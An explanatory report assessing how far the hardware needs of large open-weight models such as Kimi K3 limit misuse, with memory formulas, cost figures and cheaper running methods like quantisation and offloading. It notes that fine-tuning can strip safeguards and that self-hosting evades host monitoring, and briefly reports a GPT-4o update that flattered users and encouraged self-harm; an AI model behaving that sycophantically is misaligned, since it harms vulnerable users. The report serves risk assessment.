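# How Far the Hardware Needs of Large Open-Weight Models Limit Their Misuse

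## Why a model's size might limit its misuse

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and large language models have billions or trillions of them. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are all open-weight. A closed model such as GPT-4 stays on servers its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training process, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance written jointly by the AI safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI.

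Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but few people have machines that can run one at a useful speed. Many users therefore pay a company to run the model for them, and that company can refuse a request or close an account. If enough would-be attackers also rely on such companies, a model's size gives some protection against misuse even after its developer has released the weights. The amount of protection depends on the model, the companies that run it and who is trying to misuse it.

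### What a developer gives up on release

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Existing copies would still have worked after OpenAI took the files down.

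The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, also states in the *Public Safety* chapter of its July 2024 report on open weights that nobody can feasibly reverse a release. Some developers make recall even harder. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive complaints. Halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes.

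Patching fails for a similar reason. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one must choose to install it, and someone who wants to keep the flaw will not.

The developer also cannot see how people use private copies of the model. The company behind a closed model handles every request, so it can add safeguards against harmful use (trained refusals, filters and monitoring). It can set rules for customers in an acceptable-use policy and enforce them by refusing requests or closing accounts. It can also run know-your-customer checks to verify customers' identities before or while serving them. Someone with a private copy of the weights can leave out the filters. Removing the trained refusals takes more work because they are part of the model, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can do it.

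### Who runs the model

Running a trained model to get output is called inference. A language model produces its output one token at a time, where a token is a unit of text about as long as a short word. Inference is well suited to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A model runs at full speed only if its weights fit in the GPUs' own fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, cost about $25,000 in early 2025.

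Self-hosting means running a model on hardware one owns or rents, with no one else handling the prompts. People who self-host on rented machines get them from a compute provider, which rents out GPUs or servers but doesn't run the customer's model. A hosted inference provider, or host, runs the model on its own servers and sells access to the output. A host therefore receives the text of each request, while a compute provider normally knows who is paying and how many machines they use, but little about what the machines are doing.

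A host therefore has many of the powers that the developer gave up. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, recommends a period of hosted access before full release and notes that a provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Once the weights are public, a host has these powers only over its own customers. Unlike a customer banned from a closed model, one banned by a host of an open-weight model can try another host or rent GPUs to run the model.

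### The argument and its premises

Laid out in steps, the case for thinking that size limits misuse runs as follows.

1. The largest open-weight models need costly hardware, both to run and to retrain. An assessor tests this by estimating the hardware a particular model needs, checking whether cheaper hardware would do, and costing the removal of its safeguards.
2. Most people who might misuse such a model lack that hardware. The check on cheaper hardware bears on this too, and so does the rental market, since a person who owns no GPUs may still be able to hire them.
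3. These people therefore reach the model through hosts. The test is to find out who in fact depends on hosts.
4. Hosts can tighten their rules, checks and filters after the weights are out. The test is to look at what hosts are able to change, and whether they do.
5. So some control over the model survives its release. This is the conclusion, and it can expire, because hardware gets cheaper. The test is an estimate of how long the barrier lasts.

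Here, the hardware barrier means the money, equipment and skill a person needs to run or alter a model without a hosting provider. It includes skill because even many GPUs are of little use to someone who cannot set up the software that splits a model across them.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shows why the early premises look plausible. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is about 1.56 terabytes. *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (爱范儿, 2026), whose title means roughly "the biggest benefit of open-sourcing Kimi K3 is not that you can download it", reports that Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). The article concludes that the real beneficiaries of the release are cloud companies, hosts, businesses and application developers. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*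 (张, 2026) reports that the hosts Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten all supported the model on the day its weights came out.

### Where the argument comes from

The *Background* chapter of the NTIA report calls model size and use an important factor in whether legal means, such as take-down requests, can control the wide distribution of weights, because large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. A data-centre company can be identified and sent such a request. People sometimes cite the report as official support for the idea that size limits misuse, but this passage is about legal control over the spread of weights. It sets no size above which a model becomes safer, and it does not claim that attackers will be unable to run large models. The safety chapter lists the effects of model size and of the attacker's expertise among the things that remained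 unclear. As NTIA (2024) summarised it, the report recommended overall that the government monitor open-weight models and refrain from restricting those then available.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2025) gives a fuller account of the gap between downloading a model and using it. The paper separates release, which is whether a developer makes a component available, from access, which is whether people can do anything with it. A model can therefore be fully released while most people are still unable to use it. Access has three parts: resourcing (mainly hardware and its cost), technical usability, and utility, meaning whether the model does what the user needs, for instance in the user's language.

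Their figures also show why people turn to hosts. For Llama 3.1 405B, they put the cost of GPUs at $200,000 or more, not including servers. A host charged $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. At that rate, $200,000 would have bought about 12.5 billion output tokens, far more than one person is likely to need, so even users who could afford the hardware had little reason to buy it. People planning a crime, however, have privacy to consider as well as price. Solaiman and colleagues observe that malicious actors can run a model locally and produce harmful content unmonitored. Ordinary customers' preference for hosts therefore does not settle what attackers will do.

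Hosting can also make misuse easier, because a simple chat page removes the need for skill as well as hardware. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) gives the example of the man behind the Cybertruck bombing of January 2025, who used ChatGPT, a closed model with an easy interface. Hosting lets someone monitor users, but it also brings in people who could never have run the model themselves, so it improves safety on balance only if the host does monitor them.

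The most quoted estimate of the hardware needed comes from Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model that had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and some commentators called for limits on open-weight models before one of them caught up. Lambert replied in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He started from outside estimates that the leading closed models had 3 to 5 trillion parameters, guessed from Mythos's higher price that it was about twice as large, and arrived at 8 trillion. He estimated that serving an open-weight model of that size would take on the order of 100 H100s and cost something like $10,000 a day, perhaps with very slow output. Far fewer people could obtain those resources than could download the model's files.

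Lambert warned readers to treat these figures as rough guesses. "On the order of 100" GPUs could mean 40 or 250, and the estimate relies on a parameter count inferred from a price. His daily cost works out at about $4 per GPU per hour, which looks like a rental rate. Buying 100 H100s at $25,000 each would cost $2.5 million. Lambert is thus describing the barrier for someone who rents, which is lower than the barrier for a buyer and depends partly on whether compute providers will rent to that person.

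By November 2026, developers were making this argument in their own guidance. Tse and colleagues write that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, so the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. They also raise what is probably the most serious objection, which is that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The difficulty of removing safeguards then hinders only the first team to do it. Running the model still takes substantial compute, because the altered copy is as large as the original.

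A different worry about the first two premises concerns smaller models. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that meaningful access to open-weight models is becoming less limited to large actors with powerful computers. He cites the spread of smaller models and of compressed versions that run on consumer machines, such as those in the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026. A 2.8-trillion-parameter model is still as hard to run as before, but that barrier matters only for harms that need a model of that size. If a model that runs on a desktop can write phishing emails, the cost of running Kimi K3 does not prevent that misuse.

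### Casual users, organised groups and states

The claim that the hardware barrier limits misuse can mean at least three things: that it stops casual users, slows organised groups, or stops states. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal, and much of the disagreement about open weights arises because some people defend one of them while others attack a different one.

Casual users are individuals with a personal computer, little money to spend and no special training. The claim that the hardware barrier stops users is best supported for this group, provided it is about running the model themselves. Someone without access to 64 accelerators cannot self-host Kimi K3 at full speed. They can still use it through a host, so protection against misuse by this group depends on the least strict host they can find.

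Organised groups, such as criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and companies willing to break the law, have budgets and can recruit engineers. At Lambert's rate, using an 8-trillion-parameter model for a week costs about $70,000, a real expense but hardly prohibitive for a group that expects to take in millions. Finding the GPUs and getting the model to run on them also takes time, and dealing with a compute provider leaves records. At most, these obstacles can be said to slow such groups. Lambert accepted that many actors could still assemble the resources, and expected tools like Mythos to strengthen the best attackers without giving every teenager the means to attack.

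Very little evidence supports the claim that the hardware barrier stops states. A government that wants 100 GPUs can buy them, and export controls have not reliably stopped even private smugglers from moving far more. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. At the prices Solaiman and colleagues give, that is at least 5,000 chips, about fifty times the number Lambert says is needed. Controls on use are no more effective against states. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI at the point of inference, mostly through commercial providers. Many are in commercial use and work against users of low to medium capability, but he found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

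An assessor should decide which class of user to consider before starting, because a model's hardware needs can limit misuse by one class much more than by another.

### The order of the assessment

The assessment begins with the hardware needed to run the model at full speed, because every later figure depends on it. The next step is to look for cheaper ways to run the model. If it works acceptably on a desktop machine, hosts have little control over how people use it, and most of the remaining questions no longer matter. The cost of removing safeguards is estimated after that, as retraining can need different equipment from running the model and only one team has to do it.

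If the hardware barrier still holds, the assessor asks who it leaves dependent on hosts, and what those hosts can and do change after release. Renting hardware is the obvious way around hosts, so the assessor then asks what compute providers check before they hand over the machines. These answers describe a single date, so the next step is to estimate how long they will stay true. Only then can the assessor judge how much protection the model's size gives, and against whom.

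## Estimating the hardware a model needs

A machine that runs a model at full speed needs GPU memory for the weights, for a cache of the conversation so far, and for the software's working space. An assessor can estimate the total from published figures:

GPU memory = (total parameters × bytes per parameter) + (cache per token × tokens per conversation × conversations at once) + working overhead

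Dividing the result by the memory of one GPU gives the number of GPUs needed. That number usually rounds up to a multiple of eight, because data-centre GPUs mostly come in servers of eight, known as nodes.

### Memory for the weights

A billion parameters take up 2 GB when stored at 16 bits each, 1 GB at 8 bits and 0.5 GB at 4 bits. Storing parameters with fewer bits, known as quantisation, saves memory but can reduce accuracy. Developers now often quantise a model before they release it, so the assessor has to find out the precision of the released files. Other people may shrink the files further after release, but the assessor accounts for that when searching for cheaper hardware.

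If the download page lists file sizes, they give a better estimate of the model's size than multiplying the number of parameters by the bytes per parameter, because developers often store different parts of a model at different precisions.

A model's weights have to sit in GPU memory for it to produce text quickly. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) divides inference into two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, then produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU reads the weights from memory again and does very little calculation with each one, so memory speed limits output speed. Ordinary computer memory is much slower than GPU memory, so keeping part of the model there, known as offloading, slows the output.

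### Why every expert needs memory

A conventional model such as Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters to produce each token. Most of the largest recent models are instead mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain a large number of separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters that the model uses for one token are its active parameters.

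According to Moonshot's model card, Kimi K3 has 93 layers, 92 of which contain experts. In each of those 92 layers, a router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two additional experts process every token. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them, or 3.7%, for any one token.

This design saves calculation but not memory. The hosting company Featherless explains in a guide to running Kimi K3 that nobody can predict which experts the next token will need, so all of them have to be quickly accessible. If the router chose experts evenly and at random, 100 tokens of text would use more than 80% of the experts in a layer, and 256 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, would use 99%. Real routers choose less evenly, although Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a method for balancing the load between experts. A server that handles many users at once uses nearly all the experts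 almost immediately.

Total parameters therefore determine how much memory a model needs, while active parameters mainly affect how much calculation each token takes.

### The cache and the working overhead

A model that had to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token would be extremely slow. It instead keeps intermediate results for each token it has already read or written, in what engineers call the KV cache (for "key" and "value", the two sets of numbers it stores). For a standard design, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* computes the size in bytes as:

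2 × layers × key-value heads × size of each head × tokens × 2

The first 2 in the formula is for the key and the value that the cache holds, and the last is for the two bytes each number takes. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so its cache takes about 328 KB per token. A conversation of 4,000 tokens needs 1.3 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens needs 42.9 GB. The model's weights take 140 GB at 16 bits.

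Each conversation needs its own cache. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory for AI inference, notes that total cache size grows in proportion to the number of requests a system processes together. Ten users with 128,000-token conversations would need 429 GB of cache for that Llama model, about three times the memory its weights need.

The cache per token varies widely between designs, and a model's size is a poor guide to it. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 KB per token, while DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters but needs only 70 KB because it stores the keys and values in compressed form. For a 128,000-token conversation, the cache takes about 68 GB for Llama and 9 GB for DeepSeek.

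Kimi K3 reduces the growth further by keeping a fixed-size summary of the conversation in 69 of its 93 layers and a growing cache in only the other 24. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a release post from the team behind a widely used open-source program for serving models, the summary in one layer takes about as much memory as a growing cache would for a few thousand tokens. The summary therefore uses more memory than a cache in short conversations but much less in very long ones.

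Working overhead is the memory needed for temporary results, communication between GPUs and the software itself. It is hard to calculate in advance, so an assessor can use the margins that engineers leave. vLLM's recipe for Kimi K3 lets the program use up to 95% of each GPU's memory, and its recipe for Z.AI's GLM-5.3 sets the limit at 80% on AMD's GPUs. Leaving 5 to 20% of each GPU's memory free is therefore a reasonable allowance.

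### Four worked examples

A useful yardstick is a node of eight 80 GB GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100s, with a total of 640 GB of memory. A node of eight Nvidia H200s, a later GPU with 141 GB, has 1,128 GB. A node of eight B300s, which are newer still and have 288 GB each, has 2,304 GB.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Main precision | Weights | Do the weights fit in 640 GB? | Smallest standard set-up |
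|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 16 bits | 810 GB | No | 8 H200s, or 16 H100s |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit version | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 8 bits | about 405 GB | Yes | 8 H100s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 bits | about 671 GB | No, by about 31 GB | 8 H200s, or 16 H100s |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | about 750 billion | 39 billion | 8 bits | about 756 GB | No | 8 H200s |
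| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4 bits | 1,561 GB | No | 8 B300s, or 16 H200s |

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits and also published an 8-bit version. On eight H100s, the 8-bit weights leave about 235 GB of memory free. Each token in a conversation takes 516 KB, so this is enough for three conversations of 128,000 tokens or many more short ones.

DeepSeek-V3 needs about 5% more memory than the same node has. A person with eight H100s who wants to run it as released needs a second node, or a node of newer GPUs. The next generation of GPUs closed this gap without any change to the model, so slightly exceeding a standard machine's memory may provide little protection against misuse.

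Sources differ slightly on the size of GLM-5.3. vLLM's recipe gives about 743 billion parameters, while the model's Hugging Face page gives 753 billion, a discrepancy that Spheron, a GPU rental company, points out in its guide. JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8*, a third-party copy of the model, takes up about 756 GB at 8 bits. Eight H200s can hold the model at any of these sizes, but the cache can require more memory. vLLM advises eight H200s for ordinary use and eight B200s, with 180 GB each, for the full context of one million tokens. With the same weights loaded, the B200 node has about 680 GB left for the cache and everything else, compared with about 370 GB on the H200 node.

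Kimi K3 takes more working out. At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters come to 1.4 TB. Hyperstack, another GPU rental company, downloaded the 96 weight files and measured 1,560.94 GB. The dimensions on the model card explain nearly all of the gap:

- Each expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters.
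- Moonshot used a 4-bit format called MXFP4, which also stores one 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters. The real cost is 4.25 bits per parameter, so the experts take about 1,446 GB.
- The 16 chosen experts per layer account for about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters. The remaining 55 billion serve every token. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the parts that Moonshot left unquantised, including the attention layers and the shared experts. At 16 bits, 55 billion parameters take about 111 GB.

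These add up to 1,557 GB, within 4 GB of the measured size. An assessor doesn't need to repeat this calculation for every model, but it is a good way to check a file size that looks wrong.

Spheron calculates that a node of eight B200s, counted at 192 GB each, has 1,536 GB, about 25 GB less than the model needs. An assessor who had used the 1.4 TB estimate, which is 160 GB lower, would have concluded that the model fits.

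### The largest current release

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, and the two are the largest open-weight models available. Mistral's latest large model has 1 trillion (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

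Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, but two details could make its hardware needs different from K3's. 问舟 (2026) reports in the news article *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Moonshot replaced some of the full attention layers with a less demanding kind, which changes the resources that long conversations need. And Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page, carries the tag "8-bit precision". If Moonshot had stored every parameter at 8 bits, the weights would take about 2.8 TB and would not fit on eight B300s. But files with this tag often pack two 4-bit numbers into one 8-bit slot, so determining the weights' size requires adding up the sizes of the weight files.

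The same news report gives 5.6 TB for the model at 16 bits and about 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Both figures look like the parameter count multiplied by the bits per parameter. For Kimi K3, an estimate made this way was far from the size of the actual files.

### Loading a model and serving many users

Published hardware figures for Kimi K3 range from 8 GPUs to more than 64. They answer different questions.

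One node of eight B300s, or eight of AMD's MI355X GPUs, is enough to run Kimi K3. vLLM's release post calls this the easiest way to run the model and gives a single command for starting it, but also warns that the model barely fits. With the older B200, the minimum is 16 GPUs. vLLM's recipe also lists the H200 as verified and gives commands for two nodes of eight GPUs. Hyperstack served the model on 32 H100s in four nodes, although the H100 is not on vLLM's list of supported hardware.

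Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for running a service economically. Hyperstack explains that this is because inference becomes more efficient when more chips share a fast connection. Northflank (2026), a cloud company, notes that Moonshot has not published a minimum.

The efficiency comes from serving many users at once. When a GPU reads the weights from memory to produce a token for one user, it can use the same read to produce tokens for many others, so the cost per user falls as the number of users rises. But each user adds to the cache, which takes up memory. The weights of Kimi K3 fill about two-thirds of the memory on eight B300s, but would fill about 8% on 64 if the operator stored them once, and nearly all the rest could go to the cache.

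Serving many people from one node is harder than its 743 GB of free memory suggests. vLLM's simplest set-up splits each layer across all eight GPUs, which gives each user fast answers. But with a compressed cache like Kimi K3's, each GPU in this set-up usually keeps its own copy of much of the cache, which reduces the useful space. Runpod, which rents out such machines, recommends a single node for evaluation and for internal use by a few people at a time. Nvidia's documentation for its Dynamo serving software includes set-ups larger than one node but smaller than Moonshot's 64 accelerators, which use 16 GB300s (B300s paired with Nvidia's own processors), 32 H200s or 48 GB200s.

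The smaller number is usually the right one for misuse, because a person or small group with a harmful purpose needs a model that answers them at a reasonable speed, not one that can serve thousands of customers. In vLLM's tests, a single user received 118 tokens a second from 16 GB300s, and 370 with a small helper model that drafts tokens for the large one to check. Both speeds are far faster than anyone reads. The 64-accelerator figure matters if the harm depends on volume, such as when an attacker wants thousands of copies of the model probing different computer systems at once.

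Running a model on more nodes also takes more skill, so going from one node to two raises the barrier by more than the price of the second server. A single published command starts Kimi K3 on one node. Starting it on two takes a command on each and a fast network link between them, called InfiniBand, and faults become harder to trace.

The formula also helps to check Lambert's estimate that a model of 8 trillion parameters would take on the order of 100 H100s. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill 100 H100s, with no room for the cache. If the developer stored the model as compactly as Kimi K3, the weights would take about 4.5 TB. With some spare memory and rounding up to whole nodes, that means 64 H100s or 24 B300s. Lambert's estimate is fair for the H100, but on newer hardware the same model might need only three servers.

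### What the servers cost to buy

Featherless estimates that a server with eight H200s costs $320,000 to $420,000, and typically about $370,000, in a guide last updated on 4 September 2026. The GPUs alone cost $32,000 to $40,000 each. One server can hold DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.3, but Kimi K3 needs two, which cost roughly $740,000 together. Featherless says this figure excludes power, cooling, networking and an engineer's pay.

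Featherless sells access to Kimi K3 on its own servers, so it gains if readers decide against buying hardware. Its price range is still specific enough to check against a dealer's quote, and an assessor whose decision depends on the figure should get one. The quote should also cover a server with eight B300s, the smallest single Nvidia machine that holds Kimi K3, because a buyer will compare its price with that of two H200 servers.

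The early-2025 figure of $200,000 for Llama 3.1 405B covered only the GPUs. By Featherless's figures, a complete H200 server costs about $64,000 to $100,000 more than its GPUs alone. If an H100 server was similar, the full machine cost about $265,000 to $300,000.

Following Moonshot's advice with H200 servers would take eight of them, or 64 GPUs, and cost about $3 million at the typical price. An assessor who took this as the minimum cost of running Kimi K3 would overstate the barrier to a small group by a factor of four.

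### Common mistakes

The most damaging mistake is to count only the active parameters. For Kimi K3, 104 billion active parameters at half a byte each come to 52 GB, which would fit on a single H100. The model actually needs 30 times that much memory. Someone who made this mistake would conclude that the model's size gives no protection against misuse.

Press reports can also give the wrong number of active parameters. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, gave about 50 billion, less than half the number on the model card. The 16 experts chosen per layer hold about 49 billion, so the article's figure may leave out the parameters used for every token.

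Assuming 16 bits per weight errs in the other direction, by overstating the memory a model needs. ApX, a website that estimates the memory different models need, lists 5,409 GB of weights for Kimi K3 at 16 bits, about three and a half times the size of the download. It also gives the active parameters as 2.8 trillion. Based on its memory figure, the model would need three nodes of B300s, when one is enough. This is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding on a release, because it makes the hardware barrier look higher than it is.

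An estimate that leaves out the cache understates the hardware barrier, mainly for long conversations or many users. An assessor who looked only at GLM-5.3's weights would expect eight H200s to handle its full million-token context, but vLLM's advice to use B200s shows that they aren't enough. For one person sending short prompts, the cache often doesn't change the number of nodes needed.

A guide can also describe the model correctly but misjudge the hardware. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) gives the correct download size and explains clearly why all the experts need memory, but it concludes that no single node can run the model because the largest GPUs have less than 200 GB. Yotta Labs, which offers to supply multi-node clusters, published the guide on 31 July 2026, four days after vLLM posted its command for running Kimi K3 on one node of B300s.

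## Checking whether cheaper hardware would do

The set-ups priced so far keep every weight in GPU memory. Someone who accepts slower output or slightly worse answers can use much cheaper hardware. They can quantise the model further, offload most of it to ordinary memory, buy a desktop machine whose processor and graphics chip share one large memory, or assemble an old server from second-hand parts. During 2025 and 2026, people ran models of 671 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters in these ways, mostly at between 4 and 30 tokens per second. An assessor therefore has to estimate how fast a model would run on cheap hardware and which harmful uses that speed would allow.

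### The speed rule

Because a machine has to read the active parameters from memory for every token it writes, memory speed sets a limit for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from memory each second. For each token it writes, DeepSeek-V3 must read its 37 billion active parameters, which take up 18.5 GB at 4 bits each. *FreeToken* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the bandwidth of desktop memory as about 50 GB/s for older DDR4 and 80 to 90 GB/s for DDR5. DeepSeek-V3 could therefore write at most 2.7 tokens per second from DDR4 and 4.3 to 4.9 from DDR5. An H100's memory delivers about 3,350 GB/s, which gives a limit of 181 tokens per second for each GPU's worth of bandwidth.

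Real systems fall short of the limit. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* that KTransformers, a popular offloading program, used only about half of its server's nominal bandwidth. Half the limit is therefore a reasonable first estimate for a real system.

The rule can also underestimate speed, because it assumes that all the active parameters are read from the same memory. Even a cheap GPU can often hold the parts of a model that every token uses, leaving only the remaining experts in ordinary memory. In DeepSeek-V3, the experts the router picks make up 20.4 billion of the 37 billion active parameters. If only those are read from DDR5, the limit rises to 8 or 9 tokens per second.

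Moonshot left some of Kimi K3's parameters at 16 bits, so generating each token requires reading about 137 GB. An assessor who assumed 4 bits throughout would overestimate the model's speed by a factor of more than two.

### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantisation saves memory and also speeds up text generation, because the machine reads less data for each token. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy the full DeepSeek models lost when quantised, using nine tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. Each model is about 670 GB as released.

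| Version | Weights | Loss in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 377 GB | 0 to 1.4% |
| 3-bit, standard method | 298 GB | 0.5 to 1.9% |
| 3-bit, with more bits for sensitive parts | 281 GB | 0 to 0.3% |
| 2-bit, standard method | 228 GB | 8.9 to 14.7% |
| 2-bit, with more bits for sensitive parts | 212 GB | 0.9% |

The 4-bit version needs 568 GB in total with a 32,000-token conversation, so it fits on eight H100s, which don't have quite enough memory for DeepSeek-V3 as released.

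The losses varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the standard 2-bit method, the score of one version of V3 fell from 57.9 to 31.3 on a hard mathematics contest but only from 89.1 to 85.6 on a test of general knowledge. Such a copy is therefore still nearly as useful for looking up facts, but much worse at long reasoning. The better 2-bit method avoided most of the damage, but Zhao and colleagues tried it only on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and tried the standard method only on V3. They also didn't test long agent tasks, in which small errors can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

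Quantisation also shrinks a model less when the developer has already quantised it. Kimi K3's experts are already at 4 bits, so a 3-bit copy is only about a third smaller.

### Experts in ordinary memory

When the router picks an expert stored in ordinary memory, the machine can copy it to the GPU or have the main processor do the calculation. Offloading alone doesn't change the parameters, so in principle it slows the model without reducing its accuracy.

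Wang and colleagues built a system for a server with two processors, 1.15 TB of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090 gaming GPUs. The server reads from 24 memory modules in parallel, which gives it a nominal bandwidth of 1,228 GB/s, more than ten times a desktop's. DeepSeek-R1 generated 21.5 tokens per second at its original 8-bit precision and 28 at 4 bits. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, generated 22.4 tokens per second.

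The price of such a machine has become hard to estimate. In May 2025 *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* put a server that ran V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second at about $10,000. Wang and colleagues price ordinary server memory at about $3 per GB, a tenth of the cost of GPU memory. But a commenter on Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi K3 put a 32 GB module at $1,000 or more, which is about $31 per GB. At that price the memory in Wang and colleagues' server would cost around $36,000 instead of $3,500. An anonymous comment is weak evidence for an exact price, but an assessor should not rely on a 2025 figure.

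Gaming desktops can run these models faster than the speed rule suggests, because neighbouring tokens often use the same experts. FreeToken, a program by Yang and colleagues, keeps recently used experts in GPU memory. When that memory had space for only 11% of the experts in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, it already held 61% of the experts needed. The model generated 22 to 25 tokens per second on a single RTX 5090. The limit would have been about 12 tokens per second if all its active parameters had come from ordinary memory.

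Yang and colleagues also ran the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 at 14.9 tokens per second on one workstation GPU, in a machine with 512 GB of ordinary memory. That was twice the speed of llama.cpp, a free program that many hobbyists use. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) reports that llama.cpp began in March 2023 as a way to run Meta's LLaMA on ordinary processors and supported 17 kinds of hardware by March 2026. Software like this reduces the skill needed to run large models, as well as the hardware cost.

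The cheapest form of offloading leaves the experts on disk. A program called WASTE ran the full Kimi K3 model on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, its makers reported on Moonshot AI's page for the model. They compressed the experts to 3 bits, kept 27 GB of shared parameters in memory and fetched about 17 GB of experts from disk for each token. The model generated 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second.

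### Several small GPUs

Most offloading programs suit one person with one GPU. When several people or agents use a model at once, their requests use different experts, so the machine has to read more from slow memory. Extra GPUs often don't help, because a program that assigns certain experts to the CPU in advance still has to wait for the CPU.

*Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this problem with a system called AdaOffload. It splits every expert across all the GPUs, so that each GPU does an equal share of the calculation and the copying. Before the model is used, AdaOffload measures how long the machine takes to copy experts and to run them on the main processor, including when it does both at once. It then tracks which experts the current requests need and adjusts how many of the missing ones to copy.

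Zheng and colleagues tested three models, with 284 billion, 320 billion and 753 billion parameters, on five machines. Some had L4s, small data-centre GPUs with 24 GB of memory each, and one had two B200s. They tested the models on competition mathematics and one of them on software repair by a coding agent. On the mathematics, AdaOffload generated text on average 1.9 to 15.5 times as fast as the best rival program, depending on the model. For the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the advantage grew from 1.3 times with one request to about 2.5 times with eight. On the coding tasks, rival programs nearly always reached the 30-minute limit.

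With eight mathematics problems running at once, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran at 28.5 tokens per second on one L4 GPU and 90.8 on eight, while KTransformers got slower as GPUs were added. It is unclear whether these figures are totals or speeds per problem. If they are totals, each problem got about 3.6 tokens per second on one GPU and 11 on eight.

The setup tested in the study lowers the hardware barrier mainly for small groups, which could share one modest machine. It ran GLM-5.2 on two B200s instead of the four the model would otherwise need. But the machine still needs enough ordinary memory to hold the model's experts, about 380 GiB for GLM-5.2, and every model tested was less than a third of the size of Kimi K3.

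### Desktops with shared memory

The processor and graphics in Apple's Mac Studio share one pool of memory. The M3 Ultra version holds up to 512 GB, and the programmer Simon Willison gives its bandwidth as 819 GB/s. Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* prices the machine he tested at about $10,000. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* reports that he ran DeepSeek V3.1 on one machine at 21.1 tokens per second. That is about half the limit of 44 tokens per second that the speed rule gives at 4 bits.

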